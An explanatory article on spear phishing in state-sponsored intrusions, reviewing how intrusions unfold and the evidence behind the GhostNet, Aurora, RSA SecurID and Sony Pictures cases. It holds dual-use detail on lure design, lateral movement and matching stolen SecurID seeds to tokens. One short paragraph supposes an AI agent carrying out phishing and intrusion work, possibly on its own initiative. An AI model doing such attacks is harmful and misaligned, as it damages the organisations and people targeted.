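# Spear phishing as the entry point of major state-sponsored intrusions

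## What spear phishing is and how a state intrusion unfolds

Spear phishing means sending a deceptive message written for a particular person or small group to make them give up a password, run a program or grant access to a computer system. State-sponsored groups, meaning hackers whom a government employs, directs or shelters, have often used it to enter networks that the government wants to spy on or damage. Investigators have concluded that such messages led to the intrusions against the security company RSA in 2011, the film studio Sony Pictures in 2014 and Democratic Party staff in the United States in 2016. The amount of work the hackers still had to do after the message succeeded varied widely.

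An ordinary phisher might send one email in a bank's name to many people, hoping that some have accounts there, while a spear phisher tailors the email to its recipient, often using facts learned about that person beforehand. The FBI agent Nathan Shields draws this distinction in an affidavit accompanying the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, uses a looser definition in *Phishing* (2020), which also counts messages aimed at a whole company or industry. One email sent to every employee of a bank is spear phishing under MITRE's definition, but under Shields's only if the sender has tailored it to them. Any figure for how many intrusions begin with spear phishing therefore depends on the definition used.

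The lure, meaning the message, file or web page that carries the deception, comes in two basic forms, one for stealing login details and one for delivering malicious software. CISA's *Phishing Guidance* (2023), which the US cybersecurity agency issued jointly with the National Security Agency and the FBI, treats the two separately.

In the first form, the message leads to a fake login page. According to MITRE's *Phishing for Information*, the page may be a copy of a company's real login portal, at an address that contains parts of the real one. The page sends the attacker the victim's credentials, which are the username, password and any code or token used to prove who is logging in. Many organisations require a second factor besides the password, such as a code from a token, which stops a thief who has only the password. But MITRE also describes fake pages that relay the whole login to the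 genuine site and keep the "session cookie", the small piece of data by which a site recognises a user who has already logged in. A phishing-resistant login gives such a page nothing it can reuse, because the user's device answers only the genuine site.

In the second form, the lure gets a malicious program running on the victim's computer, usually through an attachment or a link. The file may exploit a flaw in the software that opens it. If the software's maker has not yet released a fix, the flaw is a zero-day, and updating the computer does not help. But the attacker may not need a flaw, since the lure can persuade the victim to run the program.

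A stolen password lets the attacker log in to an account from anywhere without leaving a malicious program that someone might find, but it gives access only to what that account can reach. A malicious program instead gives the attacker control of a machine inside the target's network.

### The stages of an intrusion

The best-known description of how an intrusion unfolds is the "kill chain", a military term that three engineers at the defence company Lockheed Martin borrowed in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011). It divides an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (building the malicious file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and "actions on objectives".

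In an invented engineering office, fifteen staff each have a laptop, share one file server and use an outside email service. Joan manages the projects. Piotr looks after the computers and holds the administrator's account, which gives access to every machine. A foreign state wants the office's drawings of a naval harbour.

The hackers begin by reading the office's website, which names Joan, and a conference programme that lists her talk on harbour walls. Hutchins and his co-authors give conference proceedings and mailing lists as typical sources at this stage. Shields describes the North Korean group doing similar research. Its members used services that find the email addresses of a company's staff, and they browsed Lockheed Martin's website while researching and writing to its employees.

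Joan then receives the lure, a message that seems to come from the conference's organisers, with a document attached. Real groups often reuse an existing email instead of writing one. Shields found that the North Koreans had several times copied a genuine email almost in full, replaced its links with their own, and in some cases sent the result to one of their own accounts as a test.

Joan opens the document, which looks normal, while a program installs itself in the background. The hackers now have a foothold, their first working access inside the target. A foothold can be one infected computer, as it is here, or one usable account.

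The program then contacts a command-and-control server, a computer the attackers use to send orders to infected machines and receive data from them. The connection starts from the infected laptop because the office's firewall blocks unsolicited connections from outside but lets staff browse the web, and the program can make its traffic look like browsing. Hutchins and colleagues observe that from this point on the attackers usually work by hand.

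Joan's laptop does not hold the harbour drawings, but it has kept traces of Piotr's credentials from when he once logged in to repair something. The hackers take them and enter the file server as Piotr. Moving from the first compromised machine or account to others in the network is called lateral movement. It might take an afternoon in an office of fifteen people, but it can take far longer in a ministry or a bank, where there are thousands of machines and the intruders don't know where anything is.

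In the final stage, the intruders carry out the state's objective. For espionage, they exfiltrate data, which means copying it out of the victim's network. For sabotage, they may use a wiper, malicious software that destroys data or makes computers unusable. A group can also steal data first and then run a wiper.

Hutchins and his co-authors concluded, optimistically, that because an attacker has to get through every stage of their chain, blocking any one stage stops the attempt. They also argued that attackers reuse tools and servers to save money, so a defender who studies one failed attempt is better prepared for the next. Their first point is fair when a lure succeeds, since the defender still has several chances to notice the intrusion. It fits password phishing much less well, because they defined an intrusion essentially as a malicious payload breaching a boundary. If Joan had typed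 her password into a fake page instead, the hackers could have read her mail from abroad without installing a program or running a command-and-control server. If she had ever emailed the drawings to a client, the hackers could have taken them from her mailbox without going any further.

### Deception work and technical follow-through

The example involves two kinds of work. Deception work is choosing and researching targets, then writing and sending the lures. Technical follow-through is the work of turning a foothold into theft, sabotage or publication. Some technical work comes earlier, since someone has to build the malicious file or fake page and set up the servers behind it.

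Only two stages in the Lockheed Martin list, reconnaissance and delivery, are deception work, but counting stages is a poor way to compare deception with technical work because a stage can take ten minutes or ten months. The same people may also do both kinds of work. Shields links one North Korean internet address both to the fake accounts that sent spear-phishing messages and to scanning and direct hacking of computer systems. That suggests one team, perhaps one person, did both, but it doesn't prove it, because several people can share an address. Shields cautions that several people may have shared a single email account too.

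The same split between deception and follow-through applies when AI is involved. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that carries out many-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line, might take over either part or both. An AI attacker, meaning an AI system that does most of an intrusion's work, must be able to do both unless the foothold alone achieves the goal. This holds whether it acts for people or on its own initiative.

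### What was known before 2011

Specialists already knew all this by the time of the RSA breach. In June 2005 the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre (NISCC), the British body then responsible for protecting critical networks, warned of a sustained campaign against nearly 300 organisations. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the attackers used targeted emails with an infected attachment or a link to an infected website. NISCC's director, Roger Cumming, told the Financial Times that this was "not a few hackers sitting in their bedrooms". Most of the attacks were on government institutions, and the programs sent what they gathered to internet addresses in the Far East, according to eWeek. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *UK Critical Infrastructure and Business Trojan Attacks* noted at the time that Canada and Australia had also issued warnings.

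The American warning followed on 8 July, when the government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, published *Targeted Trojan Email Attacks* (2005). It contrasted these emails with the random mailings of ordinary phishing. They seemed to come from a colleague, and their subject lines often referred to the recipient's work. Once the recipient opened the file, an attacker could collect email passwords, search network drives, upload documents and use the machine to compromise others. The warning therefore already described most of the later stages of an intrusion. The files exploited publicly known flaws, so these attackers did not depend on zero-days, but they altered their programs to get past anti-virus software.

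Those alerts described a method, while *Tracking GhostNet* (Information Warfare Monitor, March 2009) gave the first detailed public picture of a whole operation. Investigators at the Monitor, a Canadian research project, began in mid-2008 with the computers of Tibetan exile organisations, including the Dalai Lama's private office. They traced traffic from infected machines to the servers that controlled them and found that the operators had left their control pages unsecured. The pages listed at least 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries. The investigators classed 397 of these as high-value, including machines in foreign ministries, embassies and international organisations. The average infection lasted 145 days and the longest 660.

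In July 2008, attackers sent a Tibetan support network an email in the name of a pro-Tibet campaign, with a malicious Word document attached. Only 11 of 34 anti-virus products detected it. The operators could then order infected machines to download gh0st RAT, a remote-control program available to anyone on the internet, which gave them access to the victim's files, keystrokes, microphone and webcam. The report's foreword calls the approach "technically unsophisticated". It worked because the emails were plausible, and some apparently reused documents stolen from earlier victims.

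GhostNet's victims seem to match China's foreign-policy concerns, and the investigators thought the circumstantial evidence pointed most strongly to the Chinese state, but they declined to conclude that it was responsible. The high share of important victims might have arisen by chance, as infected documents passed between people who already wrote to each other, and criminals or another state could have run the network. China denied involvement, and the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard records that nobody found a conclusive link to its government.

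On 12 January 2010, Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that in mid-December the company had detected an attack on its network, originating from China, in which the intruders stole intellectual property. The intrusion became known as Operation Aurora. At least twenty other large companies had been targets, and in March 2010 Google described more than twenty other US companies as victims. Google believed that a primary goal was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that the attackers had largely failed, reaching only two accounts and seeing only subject lines and account details.

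### How the public knows, and how far to trust it

Operation Aurora is often described as a spear-phishing case. Esler (2010), in *Google's response to being attacked by China*, attributed the hacks to spear phishing within a day of Google's announcement. But Google did not explain in its post how the intruders had entered its network. It mentioned phishing only when describing a separate finding, that outsiders had been reading the accounts of dozens of other Gmail users who advocated human rights in China, "most likely via phishing scams or malware" on the users' own computers. Google also traced the attack to China without accusing the Chinese government. Villeneuve (2010), who had been one of the GhostNet investigators, pointed out the next day in *Google’s New Approach* that the government's role was unclear.

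That is typical of victims' statements. A company knows what it lost better than anyone and has little reason to invent a humiliating theft, but it chooses what to publish and may leave out details that embarrass it or would help the next attacker. It may also not know how the intrusion began. Hutchins and his co-authors write that defenders mostly detect an intrusion late and then have to reconstruct the earlier stages from whatever traces remain. The lure is among the oldest of those traces, so the first step can be the least certain.

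Forensic reports provide stronger evidence of what happened inside the machines than of who was responsible, since an attacker can route traffic through somebody else's computer in another country. The GhostNet team watched documents leaving Tibetan computers and deliberately infected a computer of its own to see what the operators would do with it. The team could not prove how the Dalai Lama's office had become infected, but offered the July 2008 email as an example of the attackers' method.

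Indictments and affidavits usually go furthest in naming people, because investigators can compel evidence that private researchers never see. The investigation behind the complaint against Park used about 100 search warrants for roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, along with some 85 formal requests to foreign governments. But an affidavit is one investigator's sworn statement, in this case made to obtain an arrest warrant, and an indictment is an accusation that a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecution's side. Shields wrote that he meant to show "merely" probable cause and had not set out everything the government knew. Park has never stood trial, so no court has tested the claims. Most other foreign officers and programmers whom the United States has charged with hacking for their governments have not stood trial either.

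The governments deny the accusations. A North Korean spokesperson denied responsibility for the attack on Sony in December 2014, but added that it "might be a righteous deed" of the country's sympathisers. Such denials are weak evidence either way, because a government can easily issue one whether or not it is responsible. Reading the filings claim by claim is more useful. Shields relies on logs when he reports that a particular address connected to a particular server on a particular day. He writes "presumably" when he describes where the link in one North Korean lure led, because the link was dead by the time the FBI obtained the email.

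## 2011: the theft of RSA's SecurID secrets

RSA, a security company near Boston owned by the data-storage firm EMC, earned a little over half of its revenue from SecurID, a defence against stolen passwords. A SecurID token, often a key fob with a small screen, displayed a number that kept changing, and the owner typed in the current number when logging in. About 40 million tokens were in use at 30,000 organisations, according to SiliconANGLE (2011). In March 2011 intruders entered RSA's network through a spear-phishing email and copied data about SecurID. By early June somebody had logged in to Lockheed Martin's network with a business partner's valid SecurID credentials.

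### The email and the spreadsheet

Uri Rivner, RSA's head of new technologies, described the break-in in a blog post on 1 April. The attackers first gathered public information about RSA's employees, partly from social media, according to Virus Bulletin's *RSA gives insight into anatomy of attack on its systems* (2011). Over two days they sent two different emails to two small groups of staff. The subject line was "2011 Recruitment Plan" and the attachment was an Excel spreadsheet of the same name, as Albanesius reported in *RSA Blames Phishing Attack for March Security Breach* (2011). Rivner did not think the recipients were especially valuable targets, according to iTnews' *Phishing and Flash flaw bagged RSA*. The mail filter sent the email to the junk folder, but one employee found it "intriguing enough" to retrieve and opened the attachment.

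Accounts differ on how many people received the emails. Rashid reported in *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details* (2011) that Rivner told a panel in June that only four employees received them. But the one email that has since come to light alone had four recipients. Either the second email went to the same people, or Rivner was counting only the group that included the victim.

Timo Hirvonen, an analyst at the Finnish security company F-Secure, found that email. From April he searched the company's collection of tens of millions of malicious files every few weeks for the spreadsheet. About five months after the attack he found it, still attached to the original email, using a tool he had written to look for files containing Flash content. Somebody, most likely an EMC or RSA employee, had uploaded the saved email on 19 March to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files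 and shares them with security companies, so the industry had held a copy for months without knowing it.

The email was dated 3 March. The attackers had forged the sender's address to make it seem to come from Beyond.com, a recruitment website. According to Qualys' *Into the Darkness* (2011), RSA's employees knew Beyond.com as a partner. The text was one line asking the reader to open the file. The email had one addressee and three people in copy, which Qualys thought made it look less like spam. Rivner had called the email "crafted well enough" to fool somebody, while Qualys found the text "too simple to look real". The attackers had taken much more care over the sender, subject and recipients than over the wording.

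Sam Curry, then RSA's chief technology officer, gave a different account of this first step in *RSA Breach*, a 2021 podcast that Cybereason made with the magazine Wired. He said that the attackers had first hacked a human-resources partner with weaker security and had entered RSA from there. The recovered email is consistent with his account, since a hacked partner would have been a good place to learn that RSA exchanged recruitment spreadsheets. But it doesn't prove it, because anyone can forge a sender's address without breaking into the sender's company.

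The email could be plain because the victim only had to open the attached spreadsheet. The spreadsheet contained a Flash object, which Excel ran automatically. The object exploited a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player (CVE-2011-0609) to install a remote-control program called Poison Ivy, and then closed Excel. Curry recalled that no message appeared asking whether to run a file. Without the flaw, the attackers would have had to persuade the victim to run a program, and a single line of text might not have been enough.

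The flaw was a zero-day when the email arrived. Adobe (2011) first warned of it eleven days later, on 14 March, and said that attackers were already using it through Excel attachments. Adobe released a fix on 21 March.

RSA called the attack "extremely sophisticated", but Wanner (2011), in *RSA/EMC*, wrote for the SANS Internet Storm Center that very little in it was. F-Secure's judgement is more useful because it assesses the parts separately: the email and Poison Ivy were simple, while the exploit and the choice of target were advanced. Nobody has published what the exploit cost. Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, told Congress that sellers auctioned zero-days on the black market to the highest bidder, so it was probably expensive. But the attackers, or several groups with access to the exploit, may have spread that cost over many victims. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that the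 security company FireEye had analysed a second spreadsheet, with a different title, that used the same flaw.

### Eleven days inside the network

Poison Ivy connected to a command-and-control server and gave the attackers full control of the employee's computer, along with every network drive the employee could open. They then had to find the SecurID data and get permission to read it. According to Rivner, they collected the credentials of ordinary users, administrators and service accounts, which programs use rather than people. They used these credentials to gain access to the accounts of staff with specialised knowledge and the administrators of particular servers.

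Next they copied data from the servers that interested them to other machines inside RSA, where they combined, compressed and encrypted it. They sent it in password-protected archives to a hacked machine at an outside hosting company, fetched the archives and then deleted them from that machine to remove the traces. RSA had a tool that should have stopped encrypted data from leaving. Dave Castignola, an RSA vice-president at the time, said in the podcast that the tool had let it through.

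On Monday 14 March, according to the first part of the podcast Malicious Life, an employee noticed a suspicious transfer and cut it off partway by shutting down production systems. Coviello later credited monitoring software from NetWitness, which RSA's owner bought soon after the breach, with revealing the unusual traffic. If the attackers got in through the email of 3 March, the intrusion lasted eleven days at most.

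Rivner said that RSA noticed the attackers only at the extraction stage, but Curry's later account is hard to reconcile with this. Curry recalled analysts watching the intruders long enough to learn that they kept regular hours and took predictable lunch breaks, and planning to throw them out "on the 15th". The analysts could not have learned this between a Monday evening and the next morning, so RSA had probably been watching at least one group for some days before the theft. Curry also remembered an incident during RSA's conference in mid-February, which his colleagues believed they had contained. If the same intruders caused it, they were inside the network before the phishing email arrived, but nobody has shown that the same intruders were responsible.

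Coviello told reporters in October 2011 that the methods pointed to two groups, both working for one nation state that he did not name (SiliconANGLE, *RSA Blames "Nation State" and Tag-Team Hackers*, 2011). Curry said that the first group consisted of about eight people who "weren't very talented", and that the second was far more professional, worked very long hours and had hacked the first. Nobody has said publicly which group sent the emails and which took the SecurID data, so different teams may have carried out the phishing and the theft.

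By Wednesday 16 March RSA was sure that it had lost SecurID data. One executive pointed out that no law or contract obliged the company to tell anyone. Coviello decided to disclose, and RSA published the news at 4 p.m. the next day. In his open letter, Coviello said RSA was confident that the stolen information did not allow "a successful direct attack" on any SecurID customer. However, attackers could use it in a broader attack to make a customer's two-factor login less effective.

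### What a stolen seed is worth

The way SecurID tokens work explains Coviello's careful wording. Each token contains a secret number called a seed, and the customer's login server holds a copy. Both put the seed and the current time through the same formula to produce the same short code, typically six digits that change every minute. The formula is one-way, so someone who sees a code cannot calculate the seed from it. The user types the code together with a PIN, and a thief who records both has about a minute to use them before the code expires.

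Seeds remove that time limit, because anyone who has a token's seed can produce its codes at any moment without the token. A thief with all of RSA's seeds would still have to work out which one belonged to the person they wanted to impersonate, but seeing one or two of that person's codes makes this easy.

A thief who had all 40 million seeds could identify the one in a target's token from two of its codes. There are a million possible six-digit codes, so about 40 tokens show the same code at any moment. The thief would capture one code, note the time, and calculate what every seed would have produced at that minute, which a computer can do quickly. That would leave about 40 candidates. Each wrong candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of also matching a second code captured at a later minute, so the chance that any wrong seed remains is about one in 25,000.

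The result barely depends on the number of tokens. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* gives the usual figure of 40 million, although Castignola spoke of "something like 80 million people" who relied on the product. With 80 million seeds, the first code would leave about 80 candidates, and the second would fail to identify the right one in one case in 12,500. If the stolen records showed which seeds RSA had shipped to which customer, the thief would have far fewer to search. Lockheed Martin, for example, was replacing 45,000 tokens in June 2011, and among 45,000 seeds a single observed code would identify the right one more than 95 times in 100.

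A thief who had the seeds still needed a user's username and PIN, and had to know which seed belonged to that user. RSA's *Required Actions for SecurID Installations*, sent to customers with the announcement, reads like a list of ways to protect this information. RSA urged customers to enforce strong PINs, to tell staff never to give credentials to anyone who asked by email or phone, and to check whether their help desks gave away useful information.

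A fake login page or a program that records keystrokes can capture the username, PIN and code that the thief still needed, since the user types them one after another. The thief still had to deceive someone at a customer, but the secrets stolen from RSA made one success much more useful, because the thief could log in again the next week with a fresh code.

### The attempt on Lockheed Martin

In May or early June 2011, Lockheed Martin found an intruder in its network. The fullest account comes from Steve Adegbite, its director of cybersecurity, in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). The intruder was using the valid credentials of one of Lockheed's business partners, including the user's SecurID token. "We almost missed it," Adegbite said, because his team first thought the intruder was a new member of the department.

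The intruder gave themselves away by going after data unrelated to the work of the person they were impersonating and by repeatedly trying to open resources that this person could not use. Lockheed's team watched for a while to learn what the intruder wanted, then shut the attack down. Adegbite said that the company lost no information, and he credited the "kill chain" method that Hutchins and his colleagues had developed at Lockheed. He was promoting the method at the time, but Coviello also told Congress that the attack had failed.

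Adegbite's account begins when the attackers already had a working login. Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin* adds that they had first broken into one of Lockheed's suppliers. No public account explains how they got into the supplier, or how they obtained the user's PIN and matched the user to a seed. Another spear-phishing email is an obvious possibility, but that is a guess.

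RSA confirmed on 2 June that the attackers had used information taken in March as "an element of an attempted broader attack" on Lockheed. It wrote to its customers that month, offering to replace the tokens of those that mainly used them to protect intellectual property and corporate networks. It offered banks and others with many consumers additional checks on risky logins instead.

Lockheed replaced its 45,000 tokens, reset every user's password and added a step to remote logins, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. Replacing all 40 million tokens in the world might have cost RSA about $52 million, according to an estimate by Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, reported in eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*. She assumed $1.30 per token, including overhead,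 support and shipping. EMC later released part of the money it had set aside for the breach as excess, and its *Form 8-K* put the released amount at about 0.1% of expected 2012 revenue.

The breach took up more staff time than these sums suggest. Curry said that within a week about 1,200 of RSA's 2,400 employees had stopped their normal jobs to deal with it. He and Castignola held hundreds of conversations with angry customers.

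### Whether the thieves could read what they took

RSA has never published exactly what it lost. After the Lockheed attempt, the British security company Sophos saw growing evidence that the thieves had the seeds, but noted that RSA had not confirmed it. Threatpost stated as fact that the thieves had the seed database.

In the podcast, Curry and Castignola gave a much more favourable version. They said the stolen SecurID material was encrypted, and RSA did not know whether the thieves also had the key. Attackers came back in April, about five weeks after the first attack, but failed because RSA's systems were still largely shut down. RSA first assumed they wanted the other half of a file they had only partly copied. In October it found evidence that they had probably come for the key. Curry concluded that they had never had it, and that the breach was "probably a non-event". RSA's managers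 decided not to announce this, to spare customers another round of headlines.

Curry's account is hard to reconcile with RSA's letter of June 2011, in which the company confirmed that somebody had used the stolen information against Lockheed. The letter deserves more weight because RSA wrote it within weeks of the events and had strong commercial reasons not to make that admission. Curry was speaking ten years later about a company whose reputation was tied to his own, and he did not describe the evidence from October. His argument also has a gap, because attackers who were looking for a key in April could have obtained it elsewhere before the Lockheed attempt in May. Both accounts could be partly right if the thieves took some other SecurID data that was not encrypted.

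Curry may still be right that the damage was smaller than people feared. In October 2011, Coviello told a House committee in *Written Testimony* (2011) that RSA knew of only one attack on another organisation in which its stolen information had played a part. Slashdot's *RSA Admits SecurID Tokens Have Been Compromised* named two more defence contractors, L-3 Communications and Northrop Grumman, but only one of the three companies had confirmed an intrusion. Northrop had suspended remote access to its network, which shows that it was worried but is weak evidence of an intrusion.

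General Keith Alexander, who headed both the National Security Agency and the US military's Cyber Command, described wider harm in written testimony of March 2012, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Top national security official pins RSA breach on China*. He said that soon after the theft, intruders had used what they stole to breach the systems of "some non-DoD users", but he did not name those users. He had access to intelligence that RSA lacked, so he may have known of victims that RSA did not. But he called the stolen items "certificates", which SecurID codes do not use, so his statement is a poor guide to the technical details.

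### The attribution to China

At the same Senate hearing, Alexander blamed China for the RSA attack. According to Breaking Defense's *China Attacked Internet Security Company RSA* (2012), he said China had stolen some of RSA's "underlying software", and that if it could do this to RSA, almost every company was vulnerable. This is the most authoritative public attribution, but he published no evidence for it.

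The public evidence linking the attack to China is suggestive but thin. Krebs on Security found that one of the internet domains in the attack was a well-known source of Poison Ivy and had appeared in earlier attacks that researchers attributed to Chinese state hackers. Several groups can share a server, though, and Poison Ivy was old and widely available. Curry said the first group's working day ran almost exactly twelve hours out of step with RSA's in Massachusetts. That fits China, but also every other country in the same time zone, and attackers who know they are being watched can choose their hours.

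Other clues concern the exploit and may not help identify the people who used it. A user called "Linxder" had last saved the second spreadsheet that FireEye analysed, and FireEye connected that name with a Chinese hacker. A Twitter account under the name of a Chinese security expert had announced a new Flash zero-day on 28 February, three days before the email to RSA, but the expert said that somebody was impersonating him. Even if a Chinese programmer wrote the exploit, a different group could have bought or received it.

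Scott Henderson, a US Army analyst who studied Chinese hackers, thought nationalist volunteers might instead have carried out the attack with Beijing's silent approval. They would still be state-sponsored under the definition that includes hackers whom a government shelters, but no official would necessarily have chosen RSA as a target. RSA's finding that both groups worked for one nation state counts against Henderson's idea, as does the second group's discipline. Outsiders cannot check Alexander's conclusion because no public affidavit sets out the evidence the way Shields's does for North Korea's hackers.

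### RSA as a route to other victims

According to what F-Secure called the current theory, a nation state wanted military secrets from Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman but could not get in because both companies used SecurID. Under this theory, it broke into RSA, took what it needed and returned to its original targets.

Good evidence supports part of this. RSA confirmed that someone had used its data against Lockheed, and the attackers had worked through several layers of accounts to reach data useful mainly for logging in to other organisations. Coviello told Congress that attackers were increasingly using one organisation to attack another, a method that state groups later used on a larger scale through software suppliers. The RSA theft also differs from Operation Aurora, where the intruders stole Google's own intellectual property.

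The claim that the attackers had already tried and failed to break into the contractors is an inference. None of the companies has described an attempt before March that SecurID stopped. RSA said in its June letter that "certain characteristics of the attack" pointed to defence secrets as the most likely motive, but it did not say what those characteristics were. It had a commercial interest in this explanation, since most of its customers did not make weapons and would have found it reassuring. But RSA also said it had acted on this belief by speeding up the replacement of defence companies' tokens, which makes the explanation more than public relations.

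The confirmed cases may also be unrepresentative. Lockheed had spent millions of dollars on detecting intruders and nearly missed this one. A smaller company might never have noticed that the thieves had abused its SecurID logins, and so would not be among the confirmed cases. The fact that only a defence contractor has confirmed an attack is therefore weak evidence that the attackers wanted only defence contractors. They may have taken the SecurID data because it could give them access to many companies, and tried Lockheed first.

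## 2014: the break-in at Sony Pictures

Sony Pictures Entertainment, Sony's Hollywood studio, planned a Christmas Day 2014 release for *The Interview*, a comedy in which the CIA recruits a talk-show host and his producer to assassinate North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. According to *The Hacking of Sony Pictures*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), North Korea's government threatened "a merciless counter-measure" in June, days after the first trailer appeared. On 24 November, wiper malware erased about half of the studio's computers. The intruders had already copied films, emails and personnel files, which they published over the following weeks.

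The best evidence of how the attackers got in is Shields's affidavit in the US Department of Justice's complaint against Park. Shields had both Sony's logs and the records of the attackers' accounts to work from.

### The lures that failed

On 2 September 2014 somebody using a Facebook account called "Andoson David" began looking up Sony's employees, the film and four of its actors, and continued on various days until 26 October. On 4 September the attackers opened another Facebook account as "John Mogabe", renamed it "WatsonHenny" an hour later, and used it for very similar searches. The same device logged in to both accounts, often within minutes, so Shields concluded that one person ran both or that several people worked closely together.

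The attackers also looked for ways to contact the actors privately. One of their Gmail accounts held seventeen guesses at email addresses, all variations on the names of three actors. On 6 September, at 1:31 a.m., Facebook sent them a genuine security alert about the "Andoson David" account. By 7:34 a.m. they had copied the alert, addressed it to one of the actors, replaced the login link and sent it to themselves as a test.

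Meanwhile the attackers were sending out a much cruder lure, which offered nude photographs of celebrities. They sent it on 2 September as a private Facebook message to somebody involved in the film's production, and on 5 September to the film's page and to a page labelled "Unofficial" that they may have mistaken for an actor's account. They then posted the link publicly on two actors' Facebook pages and on Twitter. Anybody who opened the file saw a screensaver with about ten pictures of a model, while a malicious program installed itself and started contacting ten command-and-control servers. The attackers hosted the file on the website of an ordinary American company, whose server they had hacked.

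The FBI compared the record of clicks on the shortened link with Sony's internet addresses and found no click from inside Sony's network before the attack. That check would have missed an employee who clicked at home or opened a copy that arrived as an attachment, but there is no sign that the photographs helped the attackers get in. The attackers had chosen the recipients carefully but sent them all much the same thing, so much of this hardly fit Shields's own definition of spear phishing.

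The attackers also looked for technical openings. On 22 September they registered one of their email accounts with a file-sharing service that Sony used, and on the same day somebody at a North Korean internet address scanned one of Sony's web servers. Shields does not report that either attempt gave them access.

### The email that appears to have worked

On 25 September a Sony employee received an email signed with the name of a real company executive, whose job a search would have confirmed. The email mentioned a Flash video and linked to a file. The file's name described it as the company's advertising clips, with "Adobe Flash" in brackets, but it was a program.

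Unlike the RSA attackers, the Sony attackers used no zero-day, so they had to write a more believable email, with a business, a named person and a reason to click. But the name on the email account, "Nathan Gonsalez", did not match the name of the executive who had supposedly signed the message. Shields thought the sender was hiding their identity or had forgotten to change the name.

In December 2014 a forensic team recovered the email from the employee's hard drive and found the program's file name there. The link in the email was dead by then, so nobody could download the file again to test it. The program had five internet addresses built into it, one of them in China. Sony's systems had contacted the Chinese address seven times between 26 September and 6 October, six of those times under the same employee's account. Shields wrote only that the program "appears to be" how the attackers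 got in, but the match of person, program and dates strongly supports his conclusion.

The attackers began preparing before they sent the email. They created the sending account on 3 September, using address details that did not exist. The same false details appear in five other Microsoft accounts, the earliest created on 1 July, soon after North Korea's public threat. There is no evidence that the July account was meant for Sony from the start. On 9 September somebody used another of the six accounts to register for an internet service, from an American IP address that was also built into the malicious program. The attackers therefore controlled at least one of the program's servers more than two weeks before they sent the email.

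On 15 October, nine days after the last recorded connection to the Chinese address, the attackers tried again. Posing as a design student at the University of Southern California, they wrote to another Sony employee about a job and included a link to a portfolio. They may have lost their first foothold or wanted a second one. No public source shows whether the recipient clicked the link. The accounts with the false address details were inactive for months after 21 November, which Shields thought consistent with their having been used only to get into the network.

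### Two months inside

The wiper attack came sixty days after the phishing email. According to The Independent, US investigators concluded that the hackers spent two months studying Sony's systems, and a person familiar with the investigation called them "incredibly careful, and patient".

One of the attackers' programs contained the names of about 10,000 Sony computers. No outsider could have compiled that list from the studio's website, and Shields took it as a sign that the attackers had secretly explored the network for a long time. They also had nine scripts for attacking machines that ran Unix or Linux, operating systems common on servers. Four seem to have come from known malicious programs, and the other five appear to have been written specifically for Sony.

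Less is known about how the attackers moved from one employee's computer to the rest of the network. Investigators believed that the attackers had obtained a senior IT employee's credentials, according to a CNN report that Steinberg and colleagues cite. Those credentials would have given them access to almost everything, because Sony kept data of very different sensitivity on the same servers and did not require two-factor authentication. Steinberg and colleagues add that the attackers copied files out slowly enough to blend in with the studio's normal traffic in large media files. The wiper later destroyed much of the evidence that could have confirmed these details.

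*Sony Pictures* (Elkind, 2015), a Fortune investigation that drew on more than 50 interviews and the stolen emails, describes how weak the studio's defences were. On 3 November a team from Norse, a small security company hoping to sell its services, walked into the studio's information security office and found it unlocked and empty, with the computers logged in. By then the attackers had probably been in the network for more than five weeks. Sony argued that nobody could have stopped a government, and an FBI official told the Senate that the malicious software would probably have got past 90% of the defences in private industry. That may well be true of the program that entered in September, but it is weaker evidence on whether a company should notice strangers copying out its files for weeks.

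### The wiper

On Friday 21 November several Sony executives received an email demanding money and threatening that the studio would otherwise be "bombarded as a whole". It gave no amount and did not mention the film. Sony passed the email to the FBI, according to its spokesman.

The attack came on Monday at about 7 a.m. California time. Staff who logged in heard gunshots and saw a skeleton and a message from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace, which threatened to publish the company's secrets. The first report came from a Sony workstation in Britain and the next from a call centre in Latin America. The attackers also took over about 21 of the studio's Twitter accounts.

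The program responsible, which investigators call Destover, spread from the network's servers to the computers attached to them. It overwrote data, including the master file table, which records where each file is on a disk, and the master boot record, which a computer needs to start. Elkind reports that the program overwrote the data in seven different ways to prevent anyone from recovering it.

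Within an hour, by Elkind's count, the malware had erased 3,262 of Sony's 6,797 personal computers and 837 of its 1,555 servers. To contain the damage, Sony disconnected between 7,500 and 8,000 workstations from the internet, according to Shields. His figure is larger than Elkind's total for personal computers, so the two were probably counting different things. The attackers' list was longer still, at 10,000 names, and may have included machines that Sony no longer used.

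The hour of destruction depended on the attackers' work over the previous two months. They had already learned the names of the machines and written the scripts, so the wiper did not have to locate its targets. They had good reason to run it last, because it would reveal their presence and destroy computers they had been using, and they could then expect to lose their access.

Staff told Slate (2015) that the telephone directory and voicemail were gone and that the cafeteria took only cash. The studio went back to fax machines and paid 7,000 employees with paper cheques. It then built a completely separate network because the old one might still have contained the attackers' programs.

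North Korea had already been blamed for a similar attack in March 2013, when wiper malware struck South Korean banks and broadcasters, causing damage that Steinberg and colleagues put at $700 million. The Sony attack was new in combining a wiper with a campaign to publish stolen files.

### The leaks and the threats to cinemas

The Guardians of Peace began publishing on 26 November, when they emailed about 28 Sony employees links to the company's confidential financial records. Over three weeks they released nine batches of files, along with five films, four of which had not yet reached cinemas. The files included salaries, medical records and the Social Security numbers of about 47,000 people. Sony had stored Social Security numbers in more than 600 files without a password or encryption.

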